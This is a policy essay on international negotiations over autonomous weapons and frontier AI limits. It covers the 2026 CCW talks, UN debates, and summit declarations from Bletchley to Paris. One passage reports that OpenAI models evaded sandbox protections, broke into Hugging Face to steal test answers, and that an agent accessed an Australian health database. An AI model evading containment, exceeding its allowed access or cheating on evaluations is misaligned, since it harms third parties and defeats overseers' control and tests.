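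Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 under the CCW, a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Løvold records how the wording changed.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
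| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

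Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate". Over five years, the parties changed what they asked for from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" and then to "an instrument". Despite this progress, they still had not decided whether any of it would become law.

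They left that question to the expert group, which must recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. A single government can block this recommendation.

The fight over "negotiate" may have mattered less than it seemed at 3 a.m. The 2:00 text also required consensus, so Russia or the United States could have accepted negotiations and rejected the result two years later. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably the greater concession, because the group can now fulfil its mandate with a text that contains neither.

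### Who got what they asked for

The final decision, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, mixed features of several proposals.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
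| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States had proposed a five-year mandate to produce a non-binding text. It accepted a two-year mandate that left open whether the text would be binding. The consensus model also allows a text to be stricter than the least willing party would like, as long as that party prefers it to the default. But the least willing party here was probably Russia, and it is unclear how much weaker an outcome it would have preferred.

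The treaty's supporters gave up far more, apparently because the group's existing mandate ended in 2026 and, without a decision, the official talks might have ended too. Brazil was one of the seven states that had asked for a treaty within a year. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the meeting, according to The Straits Times.

The states that refused a weak climate text in Antalya that month could still rely on the wording agreed in 2023. Supporters of a weapons treaty had no such earlier agreement, only general law that they considered inadequate.

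Officials and campaigners judged the result differently. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots saw it as the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

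### The same question where states can vote

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to move towards negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

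The draft won 97% of the votes, excluding abstentions. In Geneva, three of the draft's five opponents were enough to keep out the word "negotiate", and Russia might have been able to do so alone.

The Assembly vote overstates the demand for a treaty. It attracted 65 more states than Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva. Part of the gap arises because the Assembly has more members than the CCW, but a vote for a resolution also commits a government to very little. The UN General Assembly's 2025 draft only noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, so a government could vote for the draft and still oppose such an instrument.

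The count of 98 is therefore the better measure of demand, even though it includes states that were only open to negotiating. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77% of its membership, enough for a two-thirds majority but not for the seven-eighths majority that Climate Home News suggested for climate talks. A rule of "all but one" would not have helped either, since at least three governments opposed binding rules.

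### What the extra states changed

The case supports the tightening argument as a description of what governments want. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that had the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Without that majority, nobody would have been pressing the military powers for a treaty.

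The autonomous weapons case gives less support to the argument that adding parties loosens the rules than the phrase "lowest common denominator" implies. The text was weak because of a few governments, all of which would also have been part of a much smaller negotiation. If the United States, Russia and Israel had met alone, they would have been unlikely to agree on anything stricter. The other parties did not weaken the text, though the consensus rule kept them from strengthening it much.

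They may have raised it a little. The United States accepted an earlier deadline than it had proposed and left open the possibility of a protocol. Isolation could have caused this, as it helped to move Britain on power plants and the large emitters on 1.5°C. Or the United States could have been giving up little, since it knew it would still have a veto in 2028.

### Whether the objectors would have joined a treaty

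A defender of consensus could reply that the procedure changed nothing important, because the United States and Russia would have stayed out of any binding treaty.

Good evidence supports the first half of this claim. American opposition lasted through two administrations, and the United States voted against even a recommendation in the General Assembly, where losing had no consequences for it. Russia would not accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a mandate that bound nobody. A majority vote in Geneva might well have produced a treaty without either country, much as the vote in Dubai produced a telecommunications treaty without the United States.

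Consensus has also worked in the CCW when governments' interests allowed it. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. They followed the same procedure then, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain the failure in 2026.

But that protocol also shows a weakness in the defence. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026 only 111 of the 128 parties had joined the one on lasers. The United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and then declined to join, but they did not. Presumably they expected such a treaty to affect them anyway, perhaps by making the weapons harder to export or by putting pressure on allies who had signed.

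The consensus rule therefore stopped around 98 willing states from starting work on a treaty inside the convention, though the military powers would not have joined it anyway. The willing states can still negotiate one elsewhere, as other groups of states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

The objectors' positions were also not entirely fixed. The United States told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". With several other states, it had submitted draft articles setting out prohibitions based on that law. It disagreed with the majority partly about whether to write new law, and not only about which weapons were unacceptable. Armies have little use for weapons they cannot predict. Some of the states that refused a general commitment to negotiate might therefore have accepted a narrow ban on such weapons, but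 the conference never got far enough to test this.

### Whether a weak mandate with the military powers is worth more

Another defence accepts that consensus weakened the text but argues that this was worth it to keep the states that make the weapons involved. Even a strong treaty might protect very few people if those states stayed out, and a weak process might still make progress with them in it.

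Japan has made a version of this argument. In 2024 its government told the UN that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and it considered it important that states with advanced technology take part. 日本時事新聞 explains why this position makes sense for Japan. Russia and North Korea had just voted against the October resolution, and China had abstained. If those countries stayed out of a protocol, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

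The process has also produced some agreement between the two sides. The United States and Russia accepted the elements of September 2026, which include a shared description of the weapons and a principle that responsibility stays with people. Governments that later want a treaty can start from that description.

But the mandate itself has no depth, because it doesn't require any party to change what it does. If the final instrument only restates the laws of war, it will also have little depth, although it could make some governments apply those laws more carefully.

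The value of the military powers' presence depends on the chance that they will eventually accept a real limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a treaty among willing states would cover 30% of the world's autonomous weapons, and that the same treaty would cover nearly all of them if every military power joined. If states had to choose, waiting for the wider treaty would make sense only if its chance of success was above about 30%, or higher still if its text was weaker. After the events of November, a 30% chance of success looks optimistic for 2028.

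Waiting also gives many armies time to become dependent on AI-assisted weapons, which would make a ban harder to agree on. Armies have already used such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The talks may also delay any alternative. Rauf told Deen that a treaty process outside the CCW would depend on whether the 2027–28 talks produced meaningful results. Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks and works for the campaign group Lex International, told Reuters that an earlier draft of the mandate looked designed to keep states trapped in the consensus process for years.

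States could take part in the CCW talks while preparing a treaty elsewhere, so they do not have to choose permanently between the two. This makes the weak mandate easier to defend, as long as its supporters do not use it as a reason to wait. Without preparations elsewhere, the mandate has little value beyond the chance that Russia and the United States will change their minds.

### Many weapon makers, few frontier developers

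Autonomous weapons differ from frontier AI in ways that matter for both arguments. Many states can build or buy them, and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned before the conference that they could soon be widely accessible. A ban covering 98 states would therefore restrict some armies that could otherwise acquire these weapons, whereas a capability threshold for frontier AI that left out the United States and China would not restrict the states that could otherwise exceed it.

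A government also gives up more by supporting a weapons treaty than by supporting a limit on frontier AI training. A state that backs a weapons ban gives up something its own army might want, and it has to worry about neighbours that don't back the ban. Most states that backed a limit on frontier training would give up nothing they had planned to do. Support from 98 states is therefore stronger evidence of commitment on weapons than it would be on capability thresholds, but that many supporters should be easier to find for thresholds.

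Limits on frontier training would likely have fewer objectors than limits on weapons, too. Any state with an army and an arms industry may have a reason to resist weapons limits, while the main objectors to training limits would be the developer states and a few countries that supply or host their companies. An agreement would still need those countries to take part. The two main developer states may not be equally unwilling. The United States voted against the October resolution and China abstained, though abstaining on a recommendation does not show that China would accept a limit.

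Supporters of a weapons treaty can threaten to leave a blocked forum and write their own rules, which would have some effect even if no military power joined. States without frontier AI developers could make the same threat over capability thresholds, but states with such developers would have little reason to fear it unless the others controlled something the developers needed, such as chips, energy or access to a large market.

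## Whether states without frontier developers want stricter limits

The tightening argument expects states without frontier developers to want a strict limit on frontier training, because most of them would give up nothing by accepting one. It has four premises:

1. States without frontier developers bear much of the risk from frontier AI but do not share the developers' profits.
2. They therefore want stricter thresholds for catastrophic risks than the developer states do.
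3. They say so when it counts, meaning when a text is on the table or when speaking up could cost them something.
4. The negotiating procedure lets their preference affect the text.

Governments made many statements about AI at the UN in September 2026, and these support the first premise much better than the next two.

### Exposed to the risk, hoping for the benefits

Frontier AI has already caused trouble for outsiders. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around protections meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a French-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Australia's prime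 minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the breach happened in June and that the government did not hear of it for about three months.

These incidents were small compared with the catastrophes that strict thresholds are meant to prevent. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned the Security Council of a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, similarly said, "The risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all."

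These states get little of the developers' profits, but they hope to gain a lot from using AI. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an IMF estimate that, if conditions are right, AI could leave Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger after a decade. The World Bank has gone much further, saying that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in ten years.

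A rough calculation shows what a strict limit might cost them. If the IMF's 4% arrives in equal steps, with output 0.4% higher in the first year, 0.8% higher in the second and so on up to 4% in the tenth, the region gains 22% of one year's output over the decade. A strict limit that delayed everything by two years would reduce that gain to 14.4%, a loss of 7.6% of a year's output. A catastrophe that destroyed ten years' output would be a loss about 130 times as large, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points.

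This probably overstates the cost, because a limit on training new models would leave existing ones in use. The World Bank's forecast also depends on countries closing gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, which a capability threshold does not affect. But a delay would be far more expensive by the World Bank's figure than by the IMF's, and a government facing an election may not care much about a small change in the probability of a disaster.

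Unlike states with frontier developers, states without them don't have to weigh stricter limits against developers' profits or a national lead over rivals. So it makes sense that their exposure to AI's risks would give them an interest in stricter limits, though their governments may not see it that way.

### What governments asked for at the UN

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. The UN's summary, which the Center on International Cooperation quotes, lists "control, accountability and equitable access" as the main concerns.

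The count of 128 includes anyone who mentioned AI, whether to warn about it or to ask for more of it, so it measures attention to AI. The table sorts remarks made around that time by eight governments with few or no frontier developers. Most of them spoke at the Security Council, and reporters chose which governments to quote, so the proportions don't show how common each view is. A dash means the press coverage mentions no such request.

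| State | Control | Access or capacity | Sovereignty or a say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them | – | States should write the rules together at the UN |
| Britain | A single set of global safety standards | – | – |
| Ukraine | Human control before AI decides what happens on the battlefield | – | – |
| Liberia | Action now, to avoid a catastrophe later | – | – |
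| Pakistan | People should limit the speed and nature of future capabilities | Fair access, and no restrictions that hold other countries back | Decisions in forums open to every state |
| DR Congo | – | Developing countries should be more than users | A part in writing the standards |
| Panama | – | AI and other new technologies for early warning and for monitoring ceasefires | – |
| Russia | Human control over what AI does | – | Each state should set its own controls |

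Nobody in the table asked for less human control, and several wanted much more. But in the press coverage, none named a capability level at which a developer should have to stop. France came closest, but its principle could justify a very low threshold or a fairly high one, depending on how well people understand current models.

The most specific demands came from people who did not represent a state. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). A treaty that adopted Altman's standard and put the burden of proof on the developer would be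 stricter than anything in the table. Under the tightening argument, we would expect such proposals from Liberia or Pakistan rather than from the head of an American AI company.

Two senior UN officials also asked for common limits. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for "red lines", addressing governments that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026)), a much smaller group than the UN's membership.

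### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its Security Council presidency in September 2026 to call a meeting on frontier AI. At an earlier debate on AI, in September 2025, Council members split over whether to govern AI centrally or nationally, and some raised digital inequality (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). The 2026 meeting was the Council's first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

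Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with new global governance. The American position, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, was that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits.

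China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that he warned against forcing countries to take sides and urged them to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. China sounded much friendlier to shared governance than the United States did, but it may not want a low threshold. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a threshold strict enough to cover dangerous open models would interfere with China's own approach.

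Both developer states were therefore offering other countries access to AI, on different terms. Neither offered a stricter limit on its own developers.

The elected members from Africa, Asia and Latin America took different positions. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that week against letting "today's hesitation" turn into catastrophe. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that others had written. Her demand for influence and capacity is compatible with almost any threshold.

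Panama's position is harder to determine. Five days before the meeting, its foreign minister talked about how new technologies could help protect civilians and monitor ceasefires (La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller Martínez-Acha* (2026)). In November Panama was one of the seven states that proposed a new protocol on autonomous weapons. It was enthusiastic about some uses of AI while wanting strict limits on others, but neither position shows what it thinks about frontier training.

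Pakistan's statement is the most useful because it shows both sides of the problem. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which seems to support the tightening argument. But Dar also warned that efforts to pace the frontier must not become a new form of gatekeeping, in which a few countries set the pace and use restrictions to hold others back. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation that China has proposed, and Dar presented this as a step towards developing AI for everyone.

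The meeting was a briefing, so no member had to vote on a limit. It gives a good idea of what governments like to say about frontier AI, but it is weak evidence of what they would do in a negotiation.

### Public opinion across regions

The tightening argument faces another difficulty if governments follow public opinion. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most of the states that would take part in a global negotiation but not a small one are outside those last two regions.

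People can be excited about AI and still want a strict limit on the most dangerous systems. Someone in Brazil or Indonesia may be delighted with a translation app but not want a company to train a model that could help terrorists make a virus. Questions about excitement and nervousness mostly measure how people feel about the AI they use or expect to use. The survey also leaves out most of the world's countries, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people without an internet connection.

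Governments also do not reliably follow public opinion. North Americans are among those nervous about AI, yet the American government opposed constraints at the Security Council, and President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". On balance, the survey is a reason to doubt that most newcomers would demand strict limits, but it does not suggest that they would demand loose ones.

### Wanting AI limited without wanting a lower threshold

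Many governments want some limit on AI, but far fewer have asked for a lower threshold for frontier training. Pakistan returned to the Security Council in November 2026 to ask for guardrails against an arms race and for human control over nuclear decisions (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)). A treaty could meet both requests, and also limit battlefield AI and disinformation, without changing what any company may train.

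Whether Dar's worry about gatekeeping applies also depends on the form a limit takes. Suppose AI capability is scored from 0 to 100, the leading developers have reached 60, and Pakistan's best model is at 20. A cap of 70 that applied to everyone would stop the leaders soon and leave Pakistan free to catch up. Export controls that kept chips from Pakistan would hold it back while the leaders carried on. A government that cared mainly about inequality should support the cap and oppose the controls. Bengio's licensing proposal could have either effect, depending on who issued the licences and whether a newcomer could realistically get one.

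Strict limits sometimes conflict with access to AI. A low threshold might end the release of more capable open models, and countries that cannot afford to train their own would lose models they had counted on. Inspectors might also need powers over data centres that a government had hoped to attract.

A state that wants a strict limit may still vote for a loose one if the loose one comes with a promise of chips and training. Suppose a government's ideal limit is 70 on the scale of strictness used earlier, and it values the promise as much as 40 points on that scale. A text at 50 without the promise is 20 points from its ideal. A text at 20 with the promise is 50 points away, but the promise makes up for 40 of them, leaving a net loss of 10. The government therefore prefers the text at 20, and someone who knew only how strict a limit it wanted would predict its vote wrongly.

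This seems to me a more serious problem for the tightening argument than public excitement, because developer states have plenty of access to offer and have already begun offering it.

### Strict positions that cost nothing

Critics can object that a state without frontier developers gives up nothing by calling for strict limits. Liberia, for example, would not have to stop any training run, however low the threshold. Such a government has little reason to think hard about the right level, and it may ask for a stricter limit than it wants to look principled or to have something to trade. Developer states can then dismiss its position on the grounds that other countries would bear the burden.

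The objection is right that strict statements are poor evidence of commitment, for the same reason that a non-developer's signature on a training cap is poor evidence of depth. Signing a text such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is slightly better evidence than a speech, because others can hold a signatory to it.

States that would give up little under stricter limits can still sincerely want them. People who live downwind of a factory would lose nothing under a rule that cut its smoke, and they still want the rule. Where states vote, a sincere preference counts even if the state holding it has nothing to give up. The island states that campaigned for the 1.5°C goal had almost no emissions to cut, and they still changed the text of the Paris Agreement.

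Other governments can also test a position that is easy to take by asking the state that holds it to give something up. In the earlier example with fifteen states, the least willing party needed a payment of 40 units to accept a limit of 60. If the ten strict newcomers split that payment, each would pay 4 units and gain at least 40 from the limit. A newcomer that refused to pay 4 would probably not want the limit as much as it had said. Real governments could show their support for a limit by reporting their large data centres, blocking the re-export of chips or turning away a developer that wanted to escape the threshold.

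Türk appealed to countries in the supply chain. Those that sell chips or energy to the developers would lose business under a strict limit, so their support for one would be much stronger evidence than Liberia's.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

States that want a lower threshold may not say so. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. A country whose hospitals, banks and army run on another country's models has reason to avoid antagonizing the supplier.

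The supplier would not need to threaten much. Suppose a government values a stricter limit at 30 units, but its vote has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. Voting for the limit is then worth 0.3 units to it, so a threat to withdraw 1 unit of access would be enough to change its vote. Large forums make this worse, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome, while the supplier can still see how everyone voted.

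States can protect themselves by acting together. Brookings argues that middle powers can collectively preserve meaningful technological choice. A bloc of forty countries is much harder to punish than one, and its votes are more likely to decide the result. Rivalry between suppliers helps too, because a government that fears losing American models can turn to Chinese ones. It can also keep using an open model it has already downloaded, even if the supplier objects to how it votes.

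The record so far suggests that most states will openly disagree with countries they depend on when little is at stake. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons despite American opposition. Dar and Kayikwamba Wagner both criticised the concentration of AI in a few hands while American and Chinese officials were in the room. Governments may become more careful once a vote could stop an American or Chinese company from training a model, but no such vote has taken place.

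Dependence may also change what states ask for without silencing them. A government that relies on foreign models has good reasons to demand secure access to them, and a delegation with limited time and influence may use both to seek that access instead of stricter limits. Much of what Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo said fits this explanation.

### A mixed group of newcomers

Even a sincere and outspoken majority of states needs a procedure that lets it affect the text, and existing forums give it little help on frontier AI. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution. A majority can outvote them in the General Assembly, but the resulting resolution would not bind them. Meanwhile, the United States and China have made a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, on which other states had no vote.

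The newcomers' differences matter more under some procedures than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 188 states join the five developer states from the earlier example, whose preferred limits range from 10 to 60. Of the newcomers, 110 want a limit of 70. Another 60 put access first and want a limit of 20, but will support 70 if the text also guarantees them chips and models. The remaining 18 care most about sovereignty and want a limit of 5.

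| Decision rule | Text without guaranteed access | Text with guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 70 | 70 |
| Two-thirds majority | 20 | 70 |
| Consensus | 5 | 5 |

Under a two-thirds rule, the states that put access first decide the outcome, so it depends largely on whether the strict states or the developer states make them the better offer. Under consensus, the 110 strict states have no effect on the outcome unless they can persuade or pay the most reluctant states to agree.

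One sovereignty-minded state would have the same effect as 18. If the 188 newcomers' preferences were independent, we would need to be about 99.94% sure of each state to be 90% confident that none wanted a looser limit than every developer state. Allies tend to take similar positions, so the real odds are somewhat better, but nothing governments said in September justifies that much confidence.

At least one state without a frontier developer, Russia, has taken positions that could weaken international limits on AI. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any international dialogue should run by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. Under consensus, Russia could block a common threshold even if the United States, China and every other state had agreed to it.

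## International texts on frontier AI compared

A shared text shows what several governments could agree to put in writing, whereas a speech commits only the government that makes it. The table compares eight texts from November 2023 to November 2026.

| Text | Signatories | US and China | Decision procedure | Capability threshold | Who is to act | Verification | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
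| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Opt-in | None | Governments and developers | None | None (declaration) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US only | Opt-in | Promise to identify some | Mainly governments | None | None (declaration) |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | China only | Opt-in | None | Mainly governments | None | None (declaration) |
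| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Both | Opt-in | None | Mainly governments | None | None (principles) |
| Summary of the UN Global Dialogue, September 2026 | None | Not applicable | Two co-chairs wrote it | None agreed | Nobody | None | None (summary) |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Neither | Opt-in | Mentioned but not set | Companies, governments and UN members | A task for a possible institution | None (appeal) |
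| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | 2 governments | Both | Both must agree | None made public | The two governments | None made public | None (parallel announcements) |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Neither | Opt-in | None | Developers and governments | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | None (pledges) |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does bind its parties. The table omits it because it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no special rules for frontier models.

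### Four summits and a promise that lapsed

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The United States and China both signed it. Governments agreed to study the risks together but to write their own policies, which left each free to decide how much to do.

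Six months later, ministers meeting in Seoul agreed on a more specific text, which China did not sign. It described two kinds of AI capability that could create severe risks. A system might give meaningful help to groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also promised to identify risk thresholds, with proposals due before the next summit.

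Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a parallel promise in Seoul. Its central passage, quoted by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two research groups, commits each company to "set out thresholds" at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

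As written, that promise is stricter than anything governments have signed since. But each company sets its own threshold and can change it later, much as each government sets its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement.

The governments' proposals did not appear at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The summit's statement gave safety one short paragraph, which noted the Seoul commitments, and spent far more space on access to AI, jobs and energy use. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit against excessive regulation. One of Britain's objections was that the text did not deal properly with national security.

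Both developer states signed again in February 2026, when the New Delhi Declaration drew more signatories than any earlier summit text. The red-lines campaign had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the meeting by turning the pledges companies made in Seoul into shared risk thresholds, but the governments endorsed voluntary principles instead.

Across the four declarations, the list of signatories roughly tripled and the passages about severe risks shrank. This pattern fits dilution, but two other changes may also help explain it. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, while France held an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, so the later hosts were not trying to write the same kind of text. The American government also changed in January 2025, between Seoul and Paris. If the Seoul signatories had met again on their own that February, the United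 States would probably still have refused to discuss thresholds.

The number of signatories also doesn't explain why the Seoul text was stricter than the Bletchley text, since both had almost the same number. The obvious difference in membership was that China did not sign the Seoul text.

### A UN meeting with no text to sign

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had the widest attendance of any of these meetings. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus, but no delegation had to approve its result. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary and released it on 8 September.

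This procedure avoids the veto. Co-chairs can record an idea that a powerful government dislikes, because the summary does not commit that government to anything, but this also lets the government ignore the idea.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, child protection stood out among the recurring themes. It is easy for 170 states to agree on because no government defends harming children. Human rights were more divisive. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

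The same article found that the statements barely addressed where states should handle AI's risks to peace and security. Its authors thought access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments. As a group, the states that came to Geneva were therefore not pressing for a stricter limit on frontier training. They mostly wanted to discuss other subjects, as developing countries did in the cyber talks.

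At the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. This is harder than writing a summary, which can list disagreements, because states have to accept a common understanding. Reluctant governments may therefore regain some of the influence they lacked under the Geneva format.

### Two governments and very little detail

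The deal between the United States and China is one of the weakest texts in the table even though it has only two parties, which suggests that a large number of parties is not what makes agreements weak.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. In both versions, the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

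Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the US held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Almost all the terms that would determine how strict the arrangement is are unpublished or undecided. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public materials do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents each side must report, or what either should do after an alert. A government can hardly violate a duty to report "serious" incidents if the term is undefined. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side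 could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The channel also leaves out all other countries. After another incident like the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian database, the United States might warn China, but the deal would not require it to warn Australia.

The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to do more. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The Chinese government's public summary did not list these subjects. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 17 November, the day before the leaders of the Pacific Rim economies met in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a separate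 date for that month's AI exchange.

The deal is so thin partly because of rivalry and partly because there are too few officials who could make it work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the United States and China both need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions. Without them, it says, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The two governments' delegations had already been mismatched in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

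Keeping the talks small would solve neither problem. Other countries might even help with the second, since several have institutes that test frontier models and could help define a serious incident.

The deal has some depth, because neither government had previously promised to warn the other. Two governments can also set a clear limit when they want to. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither appears to have been planning otherwise, so they gave up little by agreeing, whereas a limit on frontier training would require major sacrifices from both.

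### The Call for Control

Two days before the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026, a coalition of mostly small and medium-sized countries published a more ambitious text. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Other leaders can still add their names.

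The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Kazakhstan, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

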